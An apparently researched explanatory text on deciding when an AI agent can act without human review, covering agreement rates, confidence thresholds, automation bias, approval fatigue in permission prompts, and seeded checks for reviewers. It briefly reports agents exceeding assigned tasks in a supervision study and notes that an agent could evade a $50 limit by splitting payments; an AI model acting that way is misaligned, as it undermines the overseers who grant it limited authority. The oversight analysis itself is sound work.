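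An average still doesn't show which kind of mistake the agent makes. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* found that GPT-5.4 was the best of the tested models at ranking X-rays but had very low sensitivity, so it missed most patients with a condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught most of them but raised many false alarms. To choose between the two models, a hospital would need to know how often each one misses a condition and how often it raises a false alarm.

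The customer-service company needs both rates too. If staff refuse 5% of small refund requests, an agent that pays every request will agree with them 95% of the time. The company's rule could also require the agent to match, for example, at least 90% of the refusals. Or the company could grant autonomy for only one of the decisions, so that the agent pays refunds without review but sends every proposed refusal to an employee.

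### Categories with too few cases

Splitting a category can remove a misleading average, but it also leaves fewer cases in each part. If the company sorted small refunds by five reasons, four price bands and ten countries, it would have 200 categories with an average of five requests a month. Measuring a reliable agreement rate in a category that small would take too long.

Errors within a single category can vary widely. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted 961 failures by AI agents in two ways. It first used eight fixed categories, the largest of which, incomplete work, held 264 failures. It then grouped failures by a specific description of what went wrong, which spread those 264 across 163 groups. The largest specific group overall had only 11 failures. The incomplete-work category was too broad to explain much, but most of the specific groups were too small to estimate a useful failure rate.

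Partial pooling is a compromise between treating each category as completely separate and merging them all. It pulls each category's rate towards the average of similar categories, and it pulls hardest on the categories with the fewest cases. In a simple version, the company starts every type of small refund with 100 imaginary cases at the 95% average, then adds the real ones:

| Type of small refund | Real cases | Matches | Own rate | Pooled estimate |
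|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken goods | 400 | 392 | 98% | 97.4% |
| Lost parcels | 20 | 20 | 100% | 95.8% |
| Gift cards | 20 | 14 | 70% | 90.8% |

For lost parcels, the estimate is (95 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 95.8%. Twenty matches in a row are encouraging but weak evidence that the agent never disagrees with staff about lost parcels. For broken goods, the 400 real cases outnumber the imaginary ones, so adding the imaginary cases barely changes the estimate.

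The number 100 is arbitrary. A full analysis uses the data to estimate how much to borrow, and borrows less when the categories' rates are far apart. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this method to decide when an evaluation of a language model has enough data. It explains that the method gives more stable estimates than either extreme, particularly when some groups have many more cases than others.

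If the agent really is bad at gift-card refunds, the pooled estimate in the gift-card row is much too high and will stay so until more cases arrive. This risk grows when the categories have little in common. Pulling account closures towards the overall rate of 97.2% in the same way would raise their estimate from 60% to 78.6%, because the agent handles addresses well. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by sharing information only among subdomains of the same domain. The company could similarly pool different types of small refund and leave account closures out. It should also not promote gift-card refunds on the pooled figure alone, since most of the evidence for that figure comes from other work.

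A new category is worth creating when its errors do a different amount of harm or the agent's rate of agreement with humans is clearly different. Refunds to a card other than the one charged meet both conditions, but refunds in different countries may meet neither.

### Assigning requests to categories

An agreement rate is only useful if requests reach the right category. A customer might choose the category from a menu, or the company might assign it using a fixed rule (such as the $50 limit), a separate model that reads each message, or the agent itself.

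Suppose a separate model mislabels 5 of the 100 account closures as address changes, perhaps because those customers wrote that they were moving abroad and wanted to close everything. The agent would then handle those five closures alone. If it got all five wrong, the agreement rate for address changes would fall only from 99% to 98.9%. At $2,000 each, the five mistakes would cost $10,000, more than the $6,000 for all 60 disagreements about actual address changes. An audit sample of 200 requests labeled as address changes would have about an 85% chance of including none of the five closures.

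The company can prevent most of this damage by checking what the agent tries to do as well as how the request was labelled. If an employee reviews every attempt to close an account, a mislabelled message cannot lead to an unreviewed closure. Jarmak similarly attaches authority to a class of action, and keeps a separate record for each class. But some categories involve the same action in different circumstances. A refund to a different card may use the same payment function as any other refund, so the software would have to check the card. It would also have to add up the payments for each order, because an agent could stay under the $50 limit by paying $40 twice.

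Letting the agent choose the category is riskier because a single misunderstanding can both cause a wrong action and remove the review that would have caught it. This happens, for example, if the agent reads a request to close an account as a request to change an address. It is safer to base the category on information that already exists, such as the amount or the destination card. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, allow groups based on such information or on the model's own behaviour, such as how difficult a question seems to be for it. A company that used groups based on the model's behaviour would have to check them again whenever it changed the model.

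New kinds of request may fit none of the five categories. If the company starts selling subscriptions, for example, customers will ask to pause them. A model that must choose one of the five will misclassify these requests, possibly as order queries. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that new treatments and previously unseen diseases can make a set of medical categories obsolete at any time.

The company therefore needs a sixth category for everything else, which never becomes autonomous. If staff notice many similar requests in it, they can create a new category for them. The new category should start with no track record, even if the agent is excellent at order queries. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a design that grants autonomy separately for each skill, starts every skill in an observation stage and requires a person's authorisation to leave it.

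### Deciding case by case from the agent's confidence

A company could avoid some of these difficulties by deciding case by case instead. The agent would act alone when confident that staff would agree, and otherwise pass the case to a person. This could identify the simple cases among the 100 account closures and the strange ones among the 6,000 address changes, which a category rule cannot do.

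The difficulty is knowing how much confidence is enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, developed a method that comes with a guarantee. Their models judged which of two AI-written answers was better, and the aim was to match the preference of most human annotators. The method has three parts:

1. To measure confidence, they show the model a few examples of human preferences and ask it to judge a new pair of answers. They repeat this up to five times with different examples and average the model's probabilities. If the answer changes with the examples, confidence is low.
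2. To choose a confidence threshold, they use about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. They begin with only the most confident cases and calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given the number of cases. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before that upper limit exceeds the rate they are willing to accept.
3. A cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no answer.

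The method guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that it will agree with people on at least the target share of the cases it answers. Jung and colleagues tested it on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with a target of 85%. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all cases and never reached the target in 1,000 random splits of the data. The method reached the target in 91% of the splits while answering 63.2% of cases, and it used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its judgments.

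Two simpler methods did much worse. The first accepted every case in which GPT-4's confidence was at least 85%, and it reached the target in only 0.1% of trials because the model was overconfident. A company that lets an agent act whenever it reports being 95% sure is using this method. The second chose the lowest threshold that gave 85% agreement on the 500 known cases, without allowing for chance, and it reached the target in 54.4% of trials with GPT-4.

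The cases the system declined were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the cases it answered. This suggests that the confidence measure picks up real ambiguity, so escalated cases are likely to be harder for the people who receive them.

The guarantee holds only if the 500 known cases are a random sample of the kind of work the system will do later. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this condition by choosing thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still reached its targets in more than 90% of trials. But the new answers came from the same site and the task did not change, so the test is only weak evidence that the method would still work for a company that starts selling subscriptions.

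The method also assumes that disagreement becomes rarer as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this does not always hold. With newer models and the same 85% target, the original method succeeded in 90.8% of trials on one dataset but only 46.9% on another, which contained human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Jin and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate confidence, using about 3,000 examples for each dataset, but this raised the lower figure only to 51.6%. These results make it very risky to rely on the guarantee without testing it on one's own work.

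Choosing between two answers is also simpler than much of what an agent does. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) points out that the link between confidence and agreement can break down when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers. An agent issuing a large refund could choose from thousands of amounts, so low confidence in one exact figure may not mean that staff would object to it.

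The averaging problem also applies here. If the agent were confident about 9,000 requests a month and matched staff on 97% of them, it would still disagree on 270, more than twice the number of account closures. Salem and colleagues measured a version of this with multiple-choice questions, using one confidence threshold for all questions to keep errors among the answered ones below 10%. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, errors in at least one group exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

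Their solution uses a tree of categories, from all questions down to questions of one subject and difficulty. The system looks for a threshold in the most specific group with enough evidence, and falls back to a broader group when necessary. A group needs at least 30 known cases to have its own threshold. On one set of science questions, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder set, one model still exceeded the limit for some groups and another did not answer any questions.

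Escalation can also affect customers unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so a single confidence threshold sends more of their cases to people. Those customers may get more careful treatment or just a longer wait, and the gap in accuracy between groups can widen.

These problems are reasons to use confidence within categories rather than in place of them. The category would set the most independent mode the agent can have, and the confidence threshold would identify cases that need more review than usual. An unusual address change would go to an employee even though address changes are autonomous, and closing an account would still need approval even when the agent is confident. Using confidence to remove review would require a separate set of human decisions for each category. Collecting the 500 cases that Jung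 and colleagues used would take five months for account closures and less than three days for address changes.

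## How human decisions are collected

The company's five agreement rates do not all measure the same thing. The 80% for large refunds and the 60% for account closures come from shadow mode, so employees decided independently. The 95% for small refunds comes from approval mode, so it partly measures how willing employees are to accept the agent's proposals. If the company moved large refunds to approval mode, the agreement rate would probably rise above 80% even if the agent stayed the same.

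Survey organisations faced this problem long before AI agents. They have one worker sort people's answers into codes and a second worker check the result. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first worker's code, as in approval mode. In independent verification, the checker codes the answer afresh, as in shadow mode. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that dependent checkers missed at least half of the coding errors. In a similar task, workers who checked a list of homes added only 81% of the missing ones. Independent checking finds more errors, but it costs more, is harder to organise and still produces some mistakes.

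### Costs and limits of shadow mode

Shadow mode adds little cost when employees would handle the requests anyway. For account closures, the company pays only to run the agent and compare its answers with the employees' answers, and the agent's mistakes affect nobody. But shadow mode saves no staff time. If an employee needs six minutes to handle a small refund from scratch and two minutes to review a proposal, the 1,000 small refunds would take 100 hours a month in shadow mode and about 33 in approval mode.

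Reviewers who see an answer first may be faster partly because they look less closely. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2024), AI support cut radiologists' average reading time per exam from 21 seconds to 13. Their sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell by 7%, but their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose by 28%.

Shadow mode works best when a request needs only one decision, and is much less useful when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a customer reports a broken mug, and the employee refunds it immediately while the agent would have asked for a photo. No photo arrives, so nobody learns what the agent would have done with it. The company can instead give the agent the employee's conversation so far and compare its next step with the employee's. But this tests the agent only in situations that an employee created, so the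 company wouldn't find out if the agent's first question tends to confuse customers.

The same difficulty affects negotiating with a supplier, finding a fault by trying one repair after another, and rewriting a program in response to test results. For software, the company can run the agent on a separate copy, as in GitHub's shadow evaluation. Long conversations with customers have to be tested in approval mode because the company can't create a separate copy of a customer.

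### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's answer because the machine gave it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

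| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. It also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

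Experience was more protective in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings normal without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 normal both times, although 30 readings are too few to rule out a small effect.

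The bias also appears with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors were offered error-free suggestions, and the other half were offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

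The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second's. The course didn't fully protect the doctors from the model's errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the course helped. The age of the model, GPT-4o, matters little because the researchers planted the errors.

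In a much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check supposedly AI-generated answers about companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors.

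Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected an answer. Those participants rejected fewer answers, both correct and incorrect. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three answers were all correct or all incorrect, so a company can't assume that seeing a few early mistakes will make its reviewers more careful.

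Labelling a decision as AI-made can reduce scrutiny of it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment that varied whether a grading error was attributed to AI. The more than 1,300 teachers who took part were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it (Monash Business School, *AI blind spot*).

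It may help if reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important cutoff of 25%, to the same side as the AI's. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Committing first therefore doesn't remove the bias completely. The 7% is not directly comparable with the figures from Dratsch and colleagues, which cover only cases where the suggestion was wrong.

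### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Reviewers in these experiments handled at most a few dozen cases, while people who supervise coding agents may see hundreds of requests in a day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do object to some things, although a plan for a whole task gives them more to object to than a single command does.

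Anthropic then measured how well people review these prompts. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline within sessions is strong evidence that long runs of prompts make review worse.

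Users also approve less by hand as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, over a similar range of experience. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the difference may reflect which users keep using the product.

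A company calculating an agreement rate should leave out automatic approvals, because they aren't human decisions. If an employee clicked "always allow" for small refunds, every later small refund would look like a match even though nobody had reviewed it.

In the developer survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The paper concludes that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

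Poor approval prompts make careful review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. The customer-service company should therefore show employees the amount, recipient and reason for a refund, rather than the agent's technical instruction to the payment system.

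Even a well-informed approval may not show what the person would have done alone, because people may allow things they would never have chosen to do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these extra actions. Thirty of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read their bank transactions, and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some may have welcomed the airport call, but they had not asked for it.

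### Three explanations for a high approval rate

Suppose staff approve 98% of the agent's answers to 2,500 order queries and correct the other 50. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **A good agent.** It made 50 mistakes, and staff caught all of them.
- **Easy cases.** Most customers asked where their parcel was, and the agent still gets most of the rarer, harder questions wrong.
- **Inattentive reviewers.** The agent made 250 mistakes, and staff caught one in five.

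Under the third possibility, an agent could make many mistakes and still have a low rejection rate. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as in Anthropic's test, a 3% rejection rate would be consistent with an agent that was wrong 22% of the time. The 22% figure is not an estimate of Claude Code's error rate, because reviewers may be better or worse at noticing ordinary mistakes than at noticing the planted command.

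The company can split the category to look for easy cases, but it needs to test its reviewers separately to tell whether agreement comes from a good agent or from inattentive reviewers.

### What counts as a match in drafts and code

An address is right or wrong, but two good replies to a customer can use completely different words. For order queries, the company's records might look like this:

| What the employee did with the draft | Replies | Agreement rate if this and all rows above count as matches |
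|---|---|---|
| Sent it unchanged | 1,500 | 60% |
| Edited it lightly without changing the content | 800 | 92% |
| Reached the same outcome by another route | 150 | 98% |
| Changed what the customer learns or receives | 50 | Not a match |

If, for example, the agent's draft includes a tracking link and the employee instead looks up the parcel and gives the delivery date, the employee has reached the same outcome by another route, because the customer learns the same thing. The 98% figure is the most useful for deciding on autonomy because it counts only changes that matter to the customer. The 60% figure is still worth recording because it shows how often staff spend time on edits.

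The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "12 May" to "21 May" swaps two digits but could leave a customer waiting at home on the wrong day, while rewriting every sentence may only make the reply friendlier. Staff could choose one of the four descriptions in the table when they send a reply, and a second employee could check some of those choices.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, a person confirms an action, and in the other, the person can change the action's details or add information first. Only the second would show a company using the agents what its staff changed.

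The company could let staff mark a reply as wrong and leave the rewriting to someone else. This should make them less tempted to accept a flawed draft, but they might reject more good ones. When Beck and colleagues didn't require a replacement figure, participants also rejected more correct answers, and their overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 68% when they had to supply one.

In shadow mode, the agent and the employee each write a reply, and the two replies will almost never match word for word. A second employee can compare them without knowing who wrote which, and judge whether the customer would learn the same facts and receive the same thing. For code, the company can run the same tests on both versions. Two versions that pass may still differ in security or speed, so a programmer should also read a sample.

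### A design for collecting better evidence

A company can keep most of the speed of approval mode and still find out how far to trust its agreement rate. To do this, it needs to include some blind reviews and seeded checks, record review times, and limit how many cases each person reviews.

For blind review, the software randomly selects 100 of the 1,000 small refunds each month and hides the agent's proposals. Employees handle these requests from scratch, as in shadow mode. This adds four minutes per request, or less than seven hours a month, and keeps staff in practice. Employees must not choose the blind cases, because they might pick easy ones.

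Suppose the agreement rate is 95% for ordinary reviews and 91% for blind ones. The gap of four percentage points estimates how much seeing the proposal increases agreement. Some of that increase may be useful, because even careful employees make mistakes when working independently, and a proposal can remind them of a rule they had forgotten. With only 100 blind cases, a gap this small could also be due to chance, so the company should combine several months of data before drawing a conclusion.

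A seeded check is a case with a known answer placed among real ones. To test reviewers, the company would mix in proposals that contain a deliberate error, such as a refund to the wrong customer, and make sure the software never carries them out. The errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including subtle ones about the refund policy. A few seeded proposals should be correct, to show how often staff reject good work. Staff should know that checks exist but not which cases they are. The company should keep the checks rare, because staff who expect frequent errors may review more carefully than they normally would.

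Review time is useful mainly for spotting decisions made too quickly for the employee to have read the request. If reading a refund request takes 20 seconds and an employee approves it in three, the company shouldn't count that approval as evidence. Longer times are a much weaker sign of how good a review was. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy, although reviewers who spent longer did somewhat better once the analysis accounted for other differences between people.

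The decline after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test suggests a starting limit of 50 cases per reviewer per day. The company has 3,500 order queries and small refunds in approval mode each month, or about 167 per working day, so it would need four reviewers, each working a little under an hour and a half a day. It should adjust the limit if its own seeded checks show that attention falls after fewer or more cases. A limit can't replace the other measures, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

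### Estimating the real error rate

Seeded checks also let the company estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose it places 20 seeded errors among the month's order queries and staff catch 12 of them, a catch rate of 60%. They also correct 2% of the agent's real proposals. If they notice 60% of real errors too, the agent's actual error rate is

2% / 0.6 ≈ 3.3%.

Out of 2,500 replies, that means about 83 errors, of which staff corrected 50 and sent 33 to customers. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

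1. **The seeded errors are as easy to notice as the real ones.** If staff catch only 31% of the agent's real errors, the rate that Beck and colleagues found for errors about the rules, the agent's error rate is about 6.5%.
2. **Staff treat seeded and real cases alike.** If they recognise the checks, the catch rate will be too high and the estimated error rate too low.
3. **Every correction fixes a real error.** If ten of the 50 corrections were unnecessary, the estimate falls to about 2.7%.
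4. **Twenty checks are enough.** Catching 12 of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which puts the error rate between about 2.5% and 5.5%.

None of these alternatives changes the decision for order queries, because even 6.5% is well below the 12.5% break-even point for review. The adjustment does matter for small refunds, where the break-even point is 5%. Their correction rate is also 5%, but it includes only the errors that staff noticed. If staff catch 80% of errors, as the break-even calculation assumes, the agent's real error rate would be 6.25%, and review would still be worth its cost.

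## Agreement with humans and being correct

Hiding the agent's proposals keeps them from influencing employees, but employees who decide alone still make mistakes. Suppose an employee refuses a refund that the customer is entitled to. If the agent would have paid it, the company records a disagreement even though the agent was right. If the agent would also have refused it, the company records a match even though both were wrong. The agreement rate can therefore be lower or higher than the agent's accuracy, which is the share of its decisions that are correct.

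### How human mistakes affect the agreement rate

Suppose for now that the only decision on a small refund is whether to pay or refuse, and that one of the two is correct. Let *h* be the employees' accuracy and *a* the agent's. The agent and the employee agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the agent is no more likely to be wrong on the requests that employees get wrong than on any others. Both are then right in a share *ha* of cases and both wrong in a share (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), so

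agreement = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

The table shows what this means if employees are right 95% of the time. The formula gives the first three rows but does not apply to the last, because an agent that copies employees makes exactly the same mistakes they do.

| Agent | Accuracy | Agreement with employees |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 95% |
| Makes fewer mistakes than employees | 97% | 92.3% |
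| Makes as many mistakes as employees | 95% | 90.5% |
| Copies every employee decision | 95% | 100% |

The perfect agent would fail the company's 97% threshold for small refunds, while the copying agent would pass. If employees are 95% accurate, an agent whose mistakes are independent of theirs can't agree with them more than 95% of the time. The company should therefore estimate how accurate its employees are before it settles on a threshold.

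The same limit applies when machine learning models are tested against imperfect labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents software for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. A model that scored much higher would be reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

A company that knows its employees' accuracy can run the formula backwards:

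*a* = (agreement − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1).

With 92.3% agreement and 95% accurate employees, this gives (0.923 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 97%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general version for people who check a model's answers. If they accept a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

*a* = (acceptance rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The earlier estimate of a 6.25% error rate for small refunds holds if employees accept every correct proposal and 20% of the wrong ones. If they also reject 2% of correct proposals, the agent's accuracy is (0.95 − 0.2) / (0.98 − 0.2), or about 96.2%, and its error rate is about 3.8%. That is below the 5% break-even point, so a few unnecessary rejections are enough to change the decision.

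### Limits that hold without independence

Independence is a strong assumption, because an unclear policy can mislead both the agent and the employee, and an agent that learned from past decisions may have learned the mistakes in them. But some limits on the agent's error rate hold no matter how the mistakes overlap.

Let *d* be the disagreement rate, *e* the employees' error rate and *x* the agent's error rate, and assume that each case has one correct answer.

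- Whenever the agent is wrong, either the employee is wrong too or the two disagree. So *x* ≤ *d* + *e*.
- Whenever the employee is wrong, either the agent is wrong too or the two disagree. So *e* ≤ *x* + *d*, which means *x* ≥ *e* − *d*.
- Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So *d* ≤ *x* + *e*, which means *x* ≥ *d* − *e*.

Together, these give

|*d* − *e*| ≤ *x* ≤ *d* + *e*.

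If the agent and employees disagree on 3% of cases and employees are wrong on 5%, the agent's error rate is between 2% and 8%. It is 2% if the employee is wrong in every disagreement, which leaves 2% of cases where both are wrong. It is 8% if the agent is wrong in every disagreement and repeats every employee mistake.

These limits are wide but often good enough for a decision. The table applies them to the five categories, using invented human error rates.

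| Task category | Disagreement rate | Human error rate | Agent error rate | Dropping review pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 1% | 1% | 0% to 2% | 2.5% |
| Order queries | 2% | 1.3% | 0.7% to 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Small refunds | 5% | 5% | 0% to 10% | 5% |
| Large refunds | 20% | 8% | 12% to 28% | 0.5% |
| Account closures | 40% | 10% | 30% to 50% | 0.125% |

Only small refunds could fall on either side of the break-even point, so the company should spend money there on finding out who is right. More cases of the same kind won't narrow the range, because its width is twice the smaller of the two rates.

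The limits also apply in approval mode, as long as the human error rate includes the agent's mistakes that employees let through. For order queries, that share was about 1.3%. The earlier estimate of the agent's error rate, 3.3%, is the upper limit in the table.

For two-way decisions, there is an exact relationship. If *w* is the share of cases that both get wrong, then

*x* = *d* − *e* + 2*w*.

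If the agent disagrees with humans on 3% of cases and humans get 5% wrong, the agent's error rate depends on *w*, the share of cases that both get wrong. The error rate is 2% if *w* is 2%, and 8% if *w* is 5%. The company cannot work out *w* from the agreement rate, because cases that both get wrong count as agreement, just like cases that both get right.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) narrow the range with an extra assumption, which for two-way decisions is that the model is right more often than wrong when people are wrong. The model's accuracy is then at least as high as its agreement with people, so an agent with 3% disagreement would have an error rate of at most 3%. They also use agreement between people to put an upper limit on human accuracy. By comparing the two limits, they concluded that some models for classifying sentiment and comparing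 sentences were already more accurate than the average human annotator.

The assumption is reasonable for an agent that applies a written refund policy, but much less safe for one that learned from the employees' past decisions.

### The bias from checking only disagreements

A company can send each disagreement to a second reviewer to find out who is right. Suppose the agent and an employee agree on 910 of 1,000 cases, and a second reviewer sides with the agent in 60 of the other 90. The company might add the 60 to the 910 and report 97% agreement. One of Utah's prescription pilots reported that agreement rose from 91% to 97% after a second review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

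The 97% is the share of cases in which at least one of two people accepted the agent's decision, not the agent's rate of agreement with either person. If the second reviewer had also seen the 910 agreed cases and rejected the agent's decision in 5% of them (about 46), that reviewer would have agreed with the agent in about 924 cases, or 92%.

The bias can only be upwards, because a second look can turn a disagreement into a match and nobody rechecks the matches. Even if the company settled the 90 disagreements by tossing a coin, the rate would rise from 91% to about 95.5%.

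Medical laboratories call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against it in guidance on diagnostic tests, using an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A definitive test matches the new test in eight of the other nine cases, which appears to raise agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But giving all 220 patients the definitive test would show that both the new and old tests were wrong for seven of the 211, so the new test's real accuracy is 212 of 220, or 96.4%.

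The same upward bias appears when researchers give a model credit for matching either of two labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), doing so would have raised a model's measured accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of how a study can introduce bias. Some researchers still use it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes retesting 62 discrepant results and reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%". But *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports its retests separately and leaves the original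 agreement figures unchanged.

The second reviewer also needs to be independent of the agent. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* examines studies that used a DNA-copying technique called PCR to settle disagreements about a new test that also relied on PCR. When only the new test found a pathogen, the retests generally supported it, as the researchers had expected. A company would have a similar problem if it used another AI model to settle disagreements.

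The remedy is to send some of the agreed cases to the second reviewer too. Suppose a senior employee reviews all 50 disagreements from 1,000 small refunds, along with a random tenth of the 950 matches, without seeing either earlier decision. The results might be:

| Cases | Reviewed | Result | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 50 of 50 | Employee wrong in 30, agent wrong in 20 | 30 employee errors, 20 agent errors |
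| Matches | 95 of 950 | Both wrong in 2 | 20 shared errors |

Each reviewed match represents ten, so the two shared errors in the sample represent about 20 overall. The agent made about 40 errors (4%) and the employees about 50 (5%). If the company had looked only at the disagreements, it would have estimated the agent's error rate at 2%.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) sets out the conditions for this kind of design. Every case needs a known chance of review, which can be high for disagreements and low for matches but never zero. The first reviewers can be biased or make the same mistakes, but the senior employee's answer must be correct by the company's chosen standard.

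The estimate of the agent's error rate is also imprecise, because one more shared error in the sample would raise it from 4% to 5%. A company close to its break-even point would need to review more of the matches.

### Comparing the agent with a colleague

If no definitive answer is available, the company can compare the agent's agreement with employees to the employees' agreement with each other. Two employees who are each 95% accurate, with independent mistakes, agree 90.5% of the time. An agent that agrees with them 92.3% of the time is therefore doing better than a colleague would. In general, if all mistakes are independent,

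agent–human agreement − human–human agreement = (2*h* − 1)(*a* − *h*).

If employees are right more than half the time, the difference is positive exactly when the agent is more accurate than they are.

This comparison could make the agent's 60% agreement rate on account closures look less bad. Suppose two employees who handle the same closures separately agree only 65% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the employees are about 77% accurate and the agent about 68%. The agent is still worse, but the company should also find out why its employees differ so much, and perhaps rewrite its policy on closures.

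The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to its medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with one pilot's AI as often as with each other, but it does not give the two rates. If the AI shared the clinicians' mistakes, equal rates would be weaker evidence that it is as accurate as they are.

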